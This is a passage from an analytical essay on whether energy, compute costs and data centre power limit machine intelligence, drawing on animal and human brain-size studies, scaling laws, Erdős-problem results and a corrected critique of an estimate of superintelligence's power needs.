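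His more basic objection is that a machine doesn't have to work like a brain. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, whereas a person needs about an hour. At 20 watts, the person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A 100-watt processor that takes 100 microseconds uses a hundredth of a joule, about seven million times less. The machine uses so much less energy because it works on the list directly, without billions of neurons to represent it.

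Even a machine that imitated neurons could take shortcuts. According to Sandberg, a detailed simulation of one neuron takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond, while a simpler model can reproduce similar behaviour with 13, about 90 times fewer. Specialised hardware might save another factor of 10 to 100. Together these savings could nearly cancel a 10,000-fold disadvantage, but only if the simpler model keeps everything that matters for intelligence, and nobody knows whether it would. Sandberg argues that the brain proves only that a system with its efficiency can exist, and that a machine might need much less energy for the same mental task.

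### Break-even power and the wage dispute

If a machine does the same work as a person in the same time, its electricity costs less than the person's pay as long as its power stays below

break-even power = hourly wage ÷ price of electricity

In an online discussion of brain efficiency, one writer claimed that a machine could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less to run than the local minimum wage. The writer assumed that a brain uses 12 watts, so the machine would use 120 kilowatts, which costs $12 an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The minimum wage in Massachusetts, where the writer lived, was then $14.25 an hour.

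A critic recalculated using 20 watts for the brain. The machine would then draw 200 kilowatts and use $18 of electricity an hour, even at $0.09 per kilowatt-hour, among the lowest US prices at the time. That exceeded both the federal minimum wage of $7.25 and what the critic took to be the highest state minimum, $15. The critic added that a commercial data centre, which also provides cooling, backup power and security, had recently quoted about $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, which would bring the cost to $80 an hour. The first writer accepted the correction and lowered the claim to 1,000 times the brain's power, which costs about $2 an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

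Neither figure for the 10,000-fold machine includes the computers, which can easily cost more than the electricity. If equipment costs $30,000 for each kilowatt it draws and lasts four years in constant use (round numbers, for illustration), it adds $0.86 to every kilowatt-hour, nearly ten times the price of the electricity. A 200-kilowatt machine would contain $6 million of equipment and cost about $189 an hour to own and run.

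The break-even power then looks like this, with the multiple of a 20-watt brain in brackets:

| Hourly pay | Electricity at $0.09 | Data centre at $0.40 | Electricity at $0.09 plus equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | 81 kW (4,000) | 18 kW (900) | 8 kW (380) |
| $15 | 167 kW (8,300) | 38 kW (1,900) | 16 kW (790) |
| $100 | 1,111 kW (56,000) | 250 kW (12,500) | 105 kW (5,300) |

The electricity for a machine 10,000 times less efficient than a brain costs more than a minimum-wage worker but much less than a specialist paid $100 an hour. With equipment included, the machine costs more than the specialist too. A machine about 1,000 times less efficient than a brain would cost roughly $19 an hour, which many employers would pay for skilled work.

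The comparison also depends on how fast the machine works and how much of the time it is used. If it did an hour of a person's work in six minutes, it could draw ten times the break-even power. An employer pays a person only for hours worked, but equipment loses value even when idle. A machine used for 40 of the 168 hours in a week would have about four times the equipment cost per useful hour of one in constant use.

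Wages determine how widely people would use such a machine, not whether it could exist. The critic thought that people would build a demonstration even if the machine were a million times less efficient than a brain. It would draw 20 megawatts and use $1,800 of electricity an hour, which is far too expensive for routine office work but could be a low price for a valuable scientific discovery. If somebody would pay for even one machine that surpassed human intelligence, then human intelligence is not a ceiling.

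Costs are also likely to fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $189 an hour would cost about $12 after two years and $3 after three. But they warn that more advanced systems may need much more compute, and that competition could force people to keep using the largest ones. Matching today's machine could therefore become much cheaper while the best available machine costs the same or more.

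## What larger brains and more compute have bought

Cheap power helps a machine only if more computation makes it more intelligent. Biologists can compare species, and people, whose brains differ in size, but they can't enlarge a brain a thousandfold. AI developers have covered a much wider range, training models with thousands of times as much compute as earlier ones.

### Self-control in 36 species

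*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a 2014 study by MacLean and colleagues that tested 567 animals from 36 species on two self-control tasks. In the A-not-B test, an animal learns to find food in one place, then watches the experimenter move it to another. Searching in the old place counts as an error. In the cylinder test, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent one, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall.

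Absolute brain volume predicted success best, and explained considerably more of the variation between species than brain volume corrected for body mass. This supports the premise that more computation helps, because adding processors to a machine increases its absolute size.

However, the link may hold only among monkeys and apes. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, MacLean and colleagues themselves found a significant correlation with brain size in those species (p below 0.01) but not in other mammals (p = 0.71). Monkeys and apes were also the only group that did better than chance in the A-not-B test. The other groups included only a few species, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed.

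Birds are stronger evidence against the idea that size is what matters. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, discusses experiments in which birds with larger brains did better than other birds on the cylinder test, yet birds did as well as primates with far larger brains. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* names the species. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, roughly a twenty-fifth of a chimpanzee's. Ravens pack their neurons much more densely than apes do, which explains part of the discrepancy, but they still have far fewer neurons than a chimpanzee. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good results for an even smaller songbird.

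The tests also measure a narrow skill. The cylinder test only requires an animal to hold back a useless movement, which *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for the larger reward, so a parrot that bumps into a transparent cylinder doesn't necessarily lack self-control.

Extra tissue therefore seems to help when brains share a design, as those of monkeys and apes do, but size is a poor guide to ability when designs differ.

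### Brain volume and test scores in people

Among people, who share a brain design, brain volume correlates only weakly with intelligence test scores. In 2015, Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and estimated the correlation at 0.24. According to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, they concluded that the literature had overestimated the link, although it survived a correction for publication bias (the tendency of journals to prefer positive results). Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 UK Biobank participants. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites 0.276 for 18,426 people in the same database.

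Squaring these figures suggests that brain volume accounts for 4 to 8 per cent of the variation in scores, about half of what Bostrom and Sandberg's figures implied. The higher estimates may still be right, because a poor test lowers the measured correlation. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* describes a reanalysis of the 2015 data in which the correlation was 0.31 in healthy adults and as high as 0.39 in studies with better tests. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, expanded the data to more than 26,000 people. They describe the correlation as positive but note that estimates of its size vary considerably between analyses.

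Even an exact correlation between brain volume and IQ would be little help in predicting the intelligence of a brain a thousand times larger. Suppose, as a round number, that one standard deviation of brain volume is 10 per cent of the average. With a correlation of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 15 IQ points, people whose brains are 10 per cent larger than average score 3.6 points higher on average. If every further tenth of the original volume added 3.6 points, a thousandfold increase would add about 36,000. If every further multiplication by 1.1 added 3.6 points, it would add about 260. Both rules fit human data equally well, since they are nearly identical over the range in which human brains vary. Even the second rule gives an IQ of about 360, which has no clear meaning because the scale ranks people against each other.

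The correlation may also not be causal. Good nutrition in childhood, for example, could improve both brain growth and test scores. Men have larger brains than women on average, but the sexes differ very little or not at all in mean intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other aspects of brain structure and connectivity compensate for the difference in size.

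### What a doubling of compute buys

AI developers can choose how large to make their models. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that language models got steadily better at predicting the next word with more parameters, training data and compute. Curves fitted to such results are called scaling laws. Later researchers corrected the details but kept the general pattern.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a more recent version to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. If y is the fraction of questions a model answers correctly,

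ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The constant depends on who built the model and when. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on.

Doubling compute adds 0.79 × log₁₀(2), or 0.24, to the log-odds of a correct answer. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Doubling its compute raises the log-odds to 0.24 and the odds to 1.27, so it scores 56 per cent. A model that starts at 90 per cent would reach 92 per cent.

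Each tenfold increase adds the same 0.79, but takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before:

| Compute | Additional compute for this step | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 100 | 90 | 1.58 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2.37 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 3.16 | 96% |

The score rises more and more slowly partly because no model can exceed 100 per cent. But even when the score is converted to log-odds, which have no ceiling, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute.

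Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, generalised this pattern in *Three Observations* (2025), claiming that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. He presented this as good news because developers can keep buying predictable gains. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *AI's Scale* (2026), takes the same logarithm as a warning about diminishing returns. He suggests that companies keep spending because they expect the best model to win most of the market, or hope that small improvements will suddenly produce a qualitative change. In the toy model of costs and benefits, a logarithm is the case s = 1, in which cheaper computation brings a useful but limited gain.

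Altman's claim goes further than the evidence, because a score on MMLU-Pro is not the same as intelligence, and the curve describes past models. Future models could depart from it if developers run out of data. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model's parameters and its training data should grow in equal proportion. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text. MacKenzie quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that developers have already used most of the internet.

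Text written by AI systems might fill the gap, but adding text does not always improve a model. Much of the Maltese text online, for example, is bad machine translation. Lonneke van der Plas, a language researcher whom MacKenzie interviewed, gets a much better Maltese model from a small, carefully chosen set of texts than from all the text available.

### Compute against algorithms

Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the best models to compute. The top model at the end of the period they studied, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the top model at the start, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Over roughly the same period, algorithmic advances shared across the industry were equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5. On the fitted curve, a factor of 5,000 adds 2.9 to the log-odds and a factor of 7.5 adds 0.7, so compute accounts for about four-fifths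 of the combined gain. The researchers themselves attribute 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's performance to scale.

Better methods matter more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer: after adjusting for release date, those at the 10th percentile needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to get the same result.

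These estimates count only training compute, and the data end in March 2025. Since then, developers have increasingly improved results by letting models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more compute each time someone uses the model.

Separating compute from algorithms is also harder than a percentage suggests, because some algorithms help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. They trained small versions of both and calculated how much compute each needed to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much at a lenient error target and 29 times as much at a stricter one, which takes larger models.

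They estimate by extrapolation that, at 2023 levels of compute, the algorithmic advances they examined had made training 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM. Two advances account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers, and the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Most of the smaller refinements tested gave less than a twofold gain each. These figures are uncertain because the largest transformer trained for the study had 29 million parameters, and leading models have many thousands of times more.

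Unlike earlier work, Genewein and colleagues attribute most algorithmic progress to many small improvements that accumulate. If progress comes from small refinements that help at any scale, a developer with little electrical power can benefit from nearly all of it. If it comes mainly from designs like the transformer, developers need a lot of compute to get the full benefit, and a developer who kept the old design would have gained much less from each additional megawatt.

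Genewein and colleagues also break down their estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. Hardware delivers 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies to 11.25 before rounding. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware supplies 17 per cent of the growth, higher spending 38 per cent and algorithms 45 per cent. Only higher spending corresponds to giving a machine more electrical power, and only loosely, because newer chips do more work per watt.

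### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined language models' test results with the prices companies charged for using them between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers.

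That roughly agrees with another claim in Altman's post, quoted by Willison (2025), that a given level of AI becomes about ten times cheaper every year. Altman's example is a 150-fold fall in the price per token between early 2023 and mid-2024. But price per token is misleading if newer models use more tokens to answer the same question, so Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of completing a whole test.

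Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the total cost still rises tenfold.

The researchers also estimated how much of the progress was associated with higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year among the models that offered the best performance for their price. Holding the cost of running the test constant cut this to 0.68, so about half the improvement was associated with higher spending. Spending mattered much less for competition mathematics and software engineering, perhaps because extra training had improved models in those areas without making them more expensive to run. However, controlling for cost made no difference among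 the seven models that set new records on GPQA-Diamond, although this sample is too small to settle the question.

### What $220,000 bought on Erdős problems

Open problems in mathematics can show whether more computation lets a machine do something people haven't done, which most tests can't show because their answers are already known. On 1 September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them as the hardest and most interesting of those still open.

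Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 conjectures, each of which a system has to prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

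Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list the results, including those from the original run:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (colouring infinite graphs) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (sets with distinct sums) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
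| 548 (trees within graphs) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (graphs that avoid a pattern) | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, attempted more than once | 0 of 172 | – |

All the attempts together used more than $220,000 of compute, or $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. Adamczewski and Bloom put the original run at roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture solved. They conclude that "spending more finds more". The extra spending did lead to three more solutions, but 11 times the money produced only two and a half times as many solutions, which looks like diminishing returns.

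The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI varied the budgets and number of attempts without a fixed plan. It had also metered Astra at an older model's lower prices, so failed attempts in the original run actually cost $545 to $572 each. This suggests the run's true total was nearer $37,000, about a sixth of the full $220,000. Astra also disproved conjecture 1 in that run, but Epoch AI did not count the result because its $405 cost exceeded the $300 limit.

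At the earlier illustrative rate of $0.95 per kilowatt-hour for electricity and equipment, $10,000 buys about 10,500 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for 60 years. The energy actually used is probably lower, since OpenAI's prices also have to cover staff and any profit. Solving one of these conjectures may therefore have taken no more energy than a mathematician's brain uses in a lifetime, not counting the energy used to train the model.

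A better model mattered at least as much as a bigger budget. Astra solved conjecture 74 in all six attempts, each for less than $300, while the other four models failed with the same budget. This is stronger evidence than the result of two solutions to none, which could have been luck in a single run. The results don't show how much of Astra's advantage came from more training compute and how much from better algorithms.

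The Lean requirement probably makes the models look weaker than they are. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines. Much of a $300 budget can go on translating into Lean an argument that a mathematician would accept as written.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures on its list by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month. This is rapid progress on problems that had gone unsolved for decades. But the list does not give the cost of solutions produced outside Epoch AI, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI used a better model or spent more.

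### Is it brute force?

One objection to such results is that the machine merely tries enormous numbers of possibilities until a proof checker accepts one, which isn't intelligence. If so, more electrical power lets the machine make more guesses but doesn't improve its thinking.

Blind guessing could hardly have produced these proofs. If each step of a proof has ten options, a 20-step proof has 10²⁰ possible versions, and a thousand times more compute extends the search only to 23 steps. Real proofs are much longer and have more options at each step, so a system that finds one must be ruling out nearly all the bad options without trying them. Bloom and Adamczewski's initial impression is that Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 contain three distinct arguments, which also suggests more than a single lucky find.

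Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that the text Astra generated for ten mathematical results in August would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. That figure covers only the successes. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI also tried other major problems without success, and did not disclose how many or what they cost. The mathematician Terence Tao has made the same complaint about AI results in general. Epoch AI's 172 failed attempts show how many failures a list of successes can omit.

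The objection is stronger when it is about originality. Bloom expected solutions to most of these conjectures to need important new ideas, but he and Adamczewski caution that a small variation on a known method can also solve a famous problem. Mathematicians have only begun to study the proofs. A correct proof counts in the argument about machines however the system found it. But if Astra mostly recombines known methods, extra power may help only with problems those methods can solve.

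### Is intelligence one quantity?

Another objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "more intelligence" has no clear meaning. The animal evidence gives this some support, since ravens match apes at holding back a movement but can't be said to match them in general. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so researchers can summarise several tests in a single factor, called general intelligence or *g*. But that factor doesn't necessarily provide a way to rank ravens or machines.

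AI systems also improve unevenly. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with difficult mathematics problems, shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. The efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles was also larger, at 186-fold compared with 41-fold. Developers can evidently improve a model's mathematics without improving everything else equally.

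The case for machines does not require a single scale of intelligence, because a system that did better than people at every important task would be more intelligent by any definition. But anyone making this case must then show that more compute improves performance on each of those tasks, not just average performance.

One weak area can also limit the whole. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows this with a model of AI research in which some tasks still need people. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ a measure of how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With unlimited compute, research output can exceed what people would produce alone by at most a factor of

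(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, an AI that can do half the tasks can multiply output by at most 5.9, however much power it has, and one that can do 90 per cent can multiply it by up to about 370. Running more copies moves output towards this limit, but only a more capable system raises the limit. Tadepalli also rejects the assumption in simpler models that enough first-year computer science students could match a leading AI researcher.

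In mathematics, machines may be weak at choosing what to work on. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that discovering the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. Epoch AI gave Astra all 68 conjectures, so the results can't show whether more compute would also help a machine produce questions as good as Erdős's.

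## The limits on power that machines do meet

A hominin with a larger brain had to find more food every day. A company that plans a larger machine needs a building, a grid connection, chips and cooling, and it may wait years for some of them. It also needs tens of billions of dollars, though electricity is one of the smaller expenses.

### The power of the largest AI sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, the power that their computing hardware can draw. In early September 2026 Colossus 2, in Mississippi, was the largest. By 6 November a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, had overtaken it:

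| Site | IT power (megawatts) | Equivalent in 20-watt brains |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 52 million |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 47 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 41 million |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The right-hand column compares power, not ability, because a brain may do far more or far less useful work per watt than a chip, depending on the task.

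The figures are also estimates of capacity, and a site doesn't always run at full power. Epoch AI infers many of them from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That would put New Carlisle between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. These figures exclude cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes that overheads multiply Amazon's power use by 1.2, which would bring New Carlisle's peak draw to about 1,240 megawatts.

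A site this large rarely does one job for one customer. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America*, which uses a different count, ranks a 921-megawatt campus near Richmond, Virginia, third. According to county permits, Meta is the tenant of five of its 16 buildings and Microsoft of four. Even a single customer may divide the power among many copies of a system.

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports a plan for a much larger campus, which would draw as much power as 500 million brains if finished.

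### Heat in chips

A brain gives off 12 to 15 milliwatts of heat per cubic centimetre, depending on whether it uses 17 watts or 20. Engineers usually measure a chip's power density by area, because the heat comes from a thin layer of silicon. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, most of it in about 8 square centimetres of silicon, which is roughly 80 watts per square centimetre. A brain using 17 watts gives off only 0.03 watts per square centimetre of its outer surface, nearly 3,000 times less.

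Chips survive this because they can run at 80 °C or more, and because a liquid can carry the heat away, much as blood does in a brain. In the most common kind of liquid cooling, water flows through a metal plate pressed against the chip. If the water warms by 10 °C, removing 700 watts takes about 17 millilitres a second, or a litre a minute. That is a third more than the blood flow through a human brain, but it removes about 40 times as much heat, because blood in the brain warms by only about 0.4 °C. With the same warming as the water, air would have to flow at 58 litres a second, which is why it is hard to cool many such chips with fans when they sit close together.

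On the same assumption, New Carlisle would have to circulate 25 cubic metres of water a second to carry the heat out of the building. If the site got rid of all its heat by evaporation, it would lose about 37 million litres of water a day. Closed systems lose far less water but need more power for fans and chillers. Cooling adds perhaps a fifth to two-fifths to the electricity a site uses, which is manageable, but it can bring the site into conflict with its neighbours over water. In September 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of data centres' water use, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

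### What spreading the work costs

No single chip could give off a gigawatt of heat, so developers divide the work among hundreds of thousands of chips. This keeps each one cool enough but puts distance between them. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it takes 1.5 microseconds to cross a 300-metre building. An H100 can do more than a billion low-precision operations in that time, so a chip that has to wait for a distant one leaves much of its computing capacity unused.

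How much the delay matters depends on how often the chips have to wait. Suppose a model needs 200 exchanges between chips, one after another, to produce each word. At 2 microseconds per exchange, they add 0.4 milliseconds to each word, and the model can still produce up to 2,500 words a second. If the chips were in two cities 1,000 kilometres apart, each exchange would take 5 milliseconds and each word would take a second.

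Training tolerates delay better, because each group of chips can work on its own batch of text for several seconds before all of them combine their corrections to the model. An extra 5 milliseconds hardly matters, but the volume of data does. Corrections to a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a terabit-per-second link. Two distant sites can therefore train one model if they exchange corrections less often, compress them or pay for very fast links.

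Extra chips therefore help most when the work divides into independent parts, and least when it is a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

### Electricity and grid connections

The world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Data centres use only a small part of that, but the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that forecasts energy use, expects their consumption to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI sites account for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

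A doubling to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 implies that the world's data centres, including those that only store photographs and stream films, now use about 500 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 per cent of the world's generation. That is an average of 57 gigawatts, about a third of the 160 gigawatts used by eight billion human brains at 20 watts each. By 2030 data centres would use about 70 per cent as much power as human brains.

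Needing a few per cent of world electricity is unlikely to stop AI from growing. The more immediate difficulty is getting several hundred megawatts to one place. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports the IEA's warning that transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as renewable power plants or large data centres. A company can therefore finish a data centre years before the grid can supply it.

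In Texas, too many companies applied for grid connections at once. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, describes a queue estimated at nearly four times the 120-gigawatt capacity of all the world's data centres today. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres while the state's grid operator, ERCOT, audited the projects in the queue. On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits.

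State regulators resumed processing those permits in November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. By then ERCOT had received answers from 93 per cent of 465 projects, and it planned to report its full findings on 10 December. Abbott had lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Residents of both parties had opposed data centres over pollution, water and the reliability of the grid.

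The 474 gigawatts overstates how much capacity companies will build, since developers often apply in several places before choosing one. The IEA makes the same point about Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, where planned capacity far exceeds the peak demand the grids can support. Companies can also build elsewhere or generate their own power, and some have installed jet engines as generators. But turbine blades are in short supply too, so companies that generate their own power wait for equipment instead of a grid connection.

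### Chips, memory and money

The IEA lists advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment as the main shortages in the supply chain. It expects these shortages to last for years and has lowered its forecast of electricity use because of them. Packaging connects a processor to its stacks of memory. A fast processor without enough memory sits idle much of the time while the model's parameters load, so a memory shortage can limit AI even where there are processors and power to spare.

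These shortages have slowed growth but not stopped it. By the IEA's count, the stock of specialised AI servers has grown 18-fold since 2020. In the two years to September 2026, 93 purpose-built AI sites that it tracks grew from under 2 gigawatts of total capacity to 17, and they should reach about 50 when finished.

Money may become the tighter limit. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate programme had about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of more than $400 billion, or roughly $57 billion per gigawatt. At $0.09 per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $0.8 billion a year, so building a one-gigawatt site would cost as much as about 70 years of its electricity. At the same rate, a 10-gigawatt campus would cost about as much as the $565 billion invested in data centres worldwide in 2025.

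The four largest cloud companies spent $413 billion on all capital projects in 2025, up 84 per cent on 2024, according to Quartz. Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. If the 2025 figure of $565 billion grew for five more years at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues give for hardware spending, it would reach $55 trillion a year, close to half of the world's economic output. The IEA expects $4 trillion of investment by 2030, which averages $800 billion a year over five years, only 1.4 times the $565 billion.

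If annual spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still let the same sum buy 4.5 times as much effective compute each year, at the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give (1.5 × 3). Growth would fall well below 11 times a year but would be far from stopping.

Companies have also committed money they have yet to earn. At the end of 2025, the five largest had signed $662 billion of leases that had not started, according to a count by the rating agency Moody's, cited by Cleanview. If AI earns less than they hope, they will still owe the rent, and lenders may refuse to fund the next round of sites. An animal that finds too little food starves within weeks, but a company can borrow against future income for years, as long as investors expect that income.

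### Stiefel and Coggan's estimate

All these shortages delay the kinds of machine that people already know how to build. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) make the much stronger claim that a machine more intelligent than people would need too much electricity for anyone to run it on present semiconductor technology.

They begin with the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, and scale up its power consumption:

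- A simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts.
- A mouse brain has about ten times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 megawatts.
- A human brain has about 1,000 times as many as a mouse's, which raises the figure to 2.7 gigawatts.
- The computer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second, so keeping up with a living brain would take about 30,000 times as much power again.

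They then apply what they call the Erasi equation:

power of a superintelligence = power of one brain × f × G × s

Here f is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to exceed, and s is the factor by which it has to exceed it. The calculation uses 12 watts for the brain, 2.7 × 10¹³ for f, 8 billion for G, and 3 for s, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The answer is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the output of the Sun. If the machine has to beat only one person, G is 1 and the answer is 970 terawatts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

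Stiefel and Coggan make an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million, but they state 900 million and use that figure in f. Correcting the error divides both answers by four. The machine that has to beat one person would then need 243 terawatts, still 200 times US capacity.

Stiefel and Coggan divide by the 12 watts to find f and then multiply by it again in the equation, so neither that figure nor the efficiency of real brains affects the result. The result is the power of the Blue Brain simulation, scaled up, which is a reasonable estimate of the power needed to simulate a human brain in that much detail on that computer. Whether it applies to superintelligence depends on whether an intelligent machine has to do the same computation.

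Stiefel and Coggan argue that it does. A neuron's output depends on its branching shape, its genes and many networks of molecules, and they are certain that the simplified "point neurons" of most AI systems are inadequate. They accept that a machine need not copy the biology exactly, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation. They also regard their figure as a lower bound, because the simulation leaves out much of what happens in a cell.

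That is an extreme estimate of how much the brain computes. At full use, the simulating computer did about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for each second of activity in 10 million neurons. Scaled up to a whole human brain, the figure is about 4 × 10²³ operations a second, some 400,000 times the median estimate of 10¹⁸ that Sandberg cites. Much of this computation reproduces chemistry that may have little to do with the signals a neuron sends to its neighbours.

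They also accept that a machine without the biological detail might need 1,000 times less power, but write that this would reduce the problem without solving it. For a machine that has to beat one person, that saving would nearly solve the problem. The corrected figure falls to 243 gigawatts, which is a fifth of US generating capacity but still about twice the capacity of all the world's data centres.

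The table shows how the equation responds to f, with 12 watts for the brain and a margin of 3:

| Value of f | To beat one person | To beat 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10¹³ (Stiefel and Coggan) | 970 terawatts | 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts |
| 6.75 × 10⁹ (corrected, with the thousandfold saving) | 243 gigawatts | 1.9 × 10²¹ watts |
| 10,000 | 360 kilowatts | 2,880 terawatts |
| 1 (as efficient as a brain) | 36 watts | 288 gigawatts |

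Energy is an insurmountable barrier for a single machine only if f is enormous. Matching all of humanity brain for brain, however, would take more than twice the capacity of today's data centres, even for a machine as efficient as a brain. This calculation adds up people's brains as if each contributed separately, but Stiefel and Coggan accept that ten people working together do not produce ten times the output of one. Many people spend their time on the same tasks, so a machine would not necessarily need 8 billion brains' worth of computation to outdo what people achieve together.

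### What later systems show

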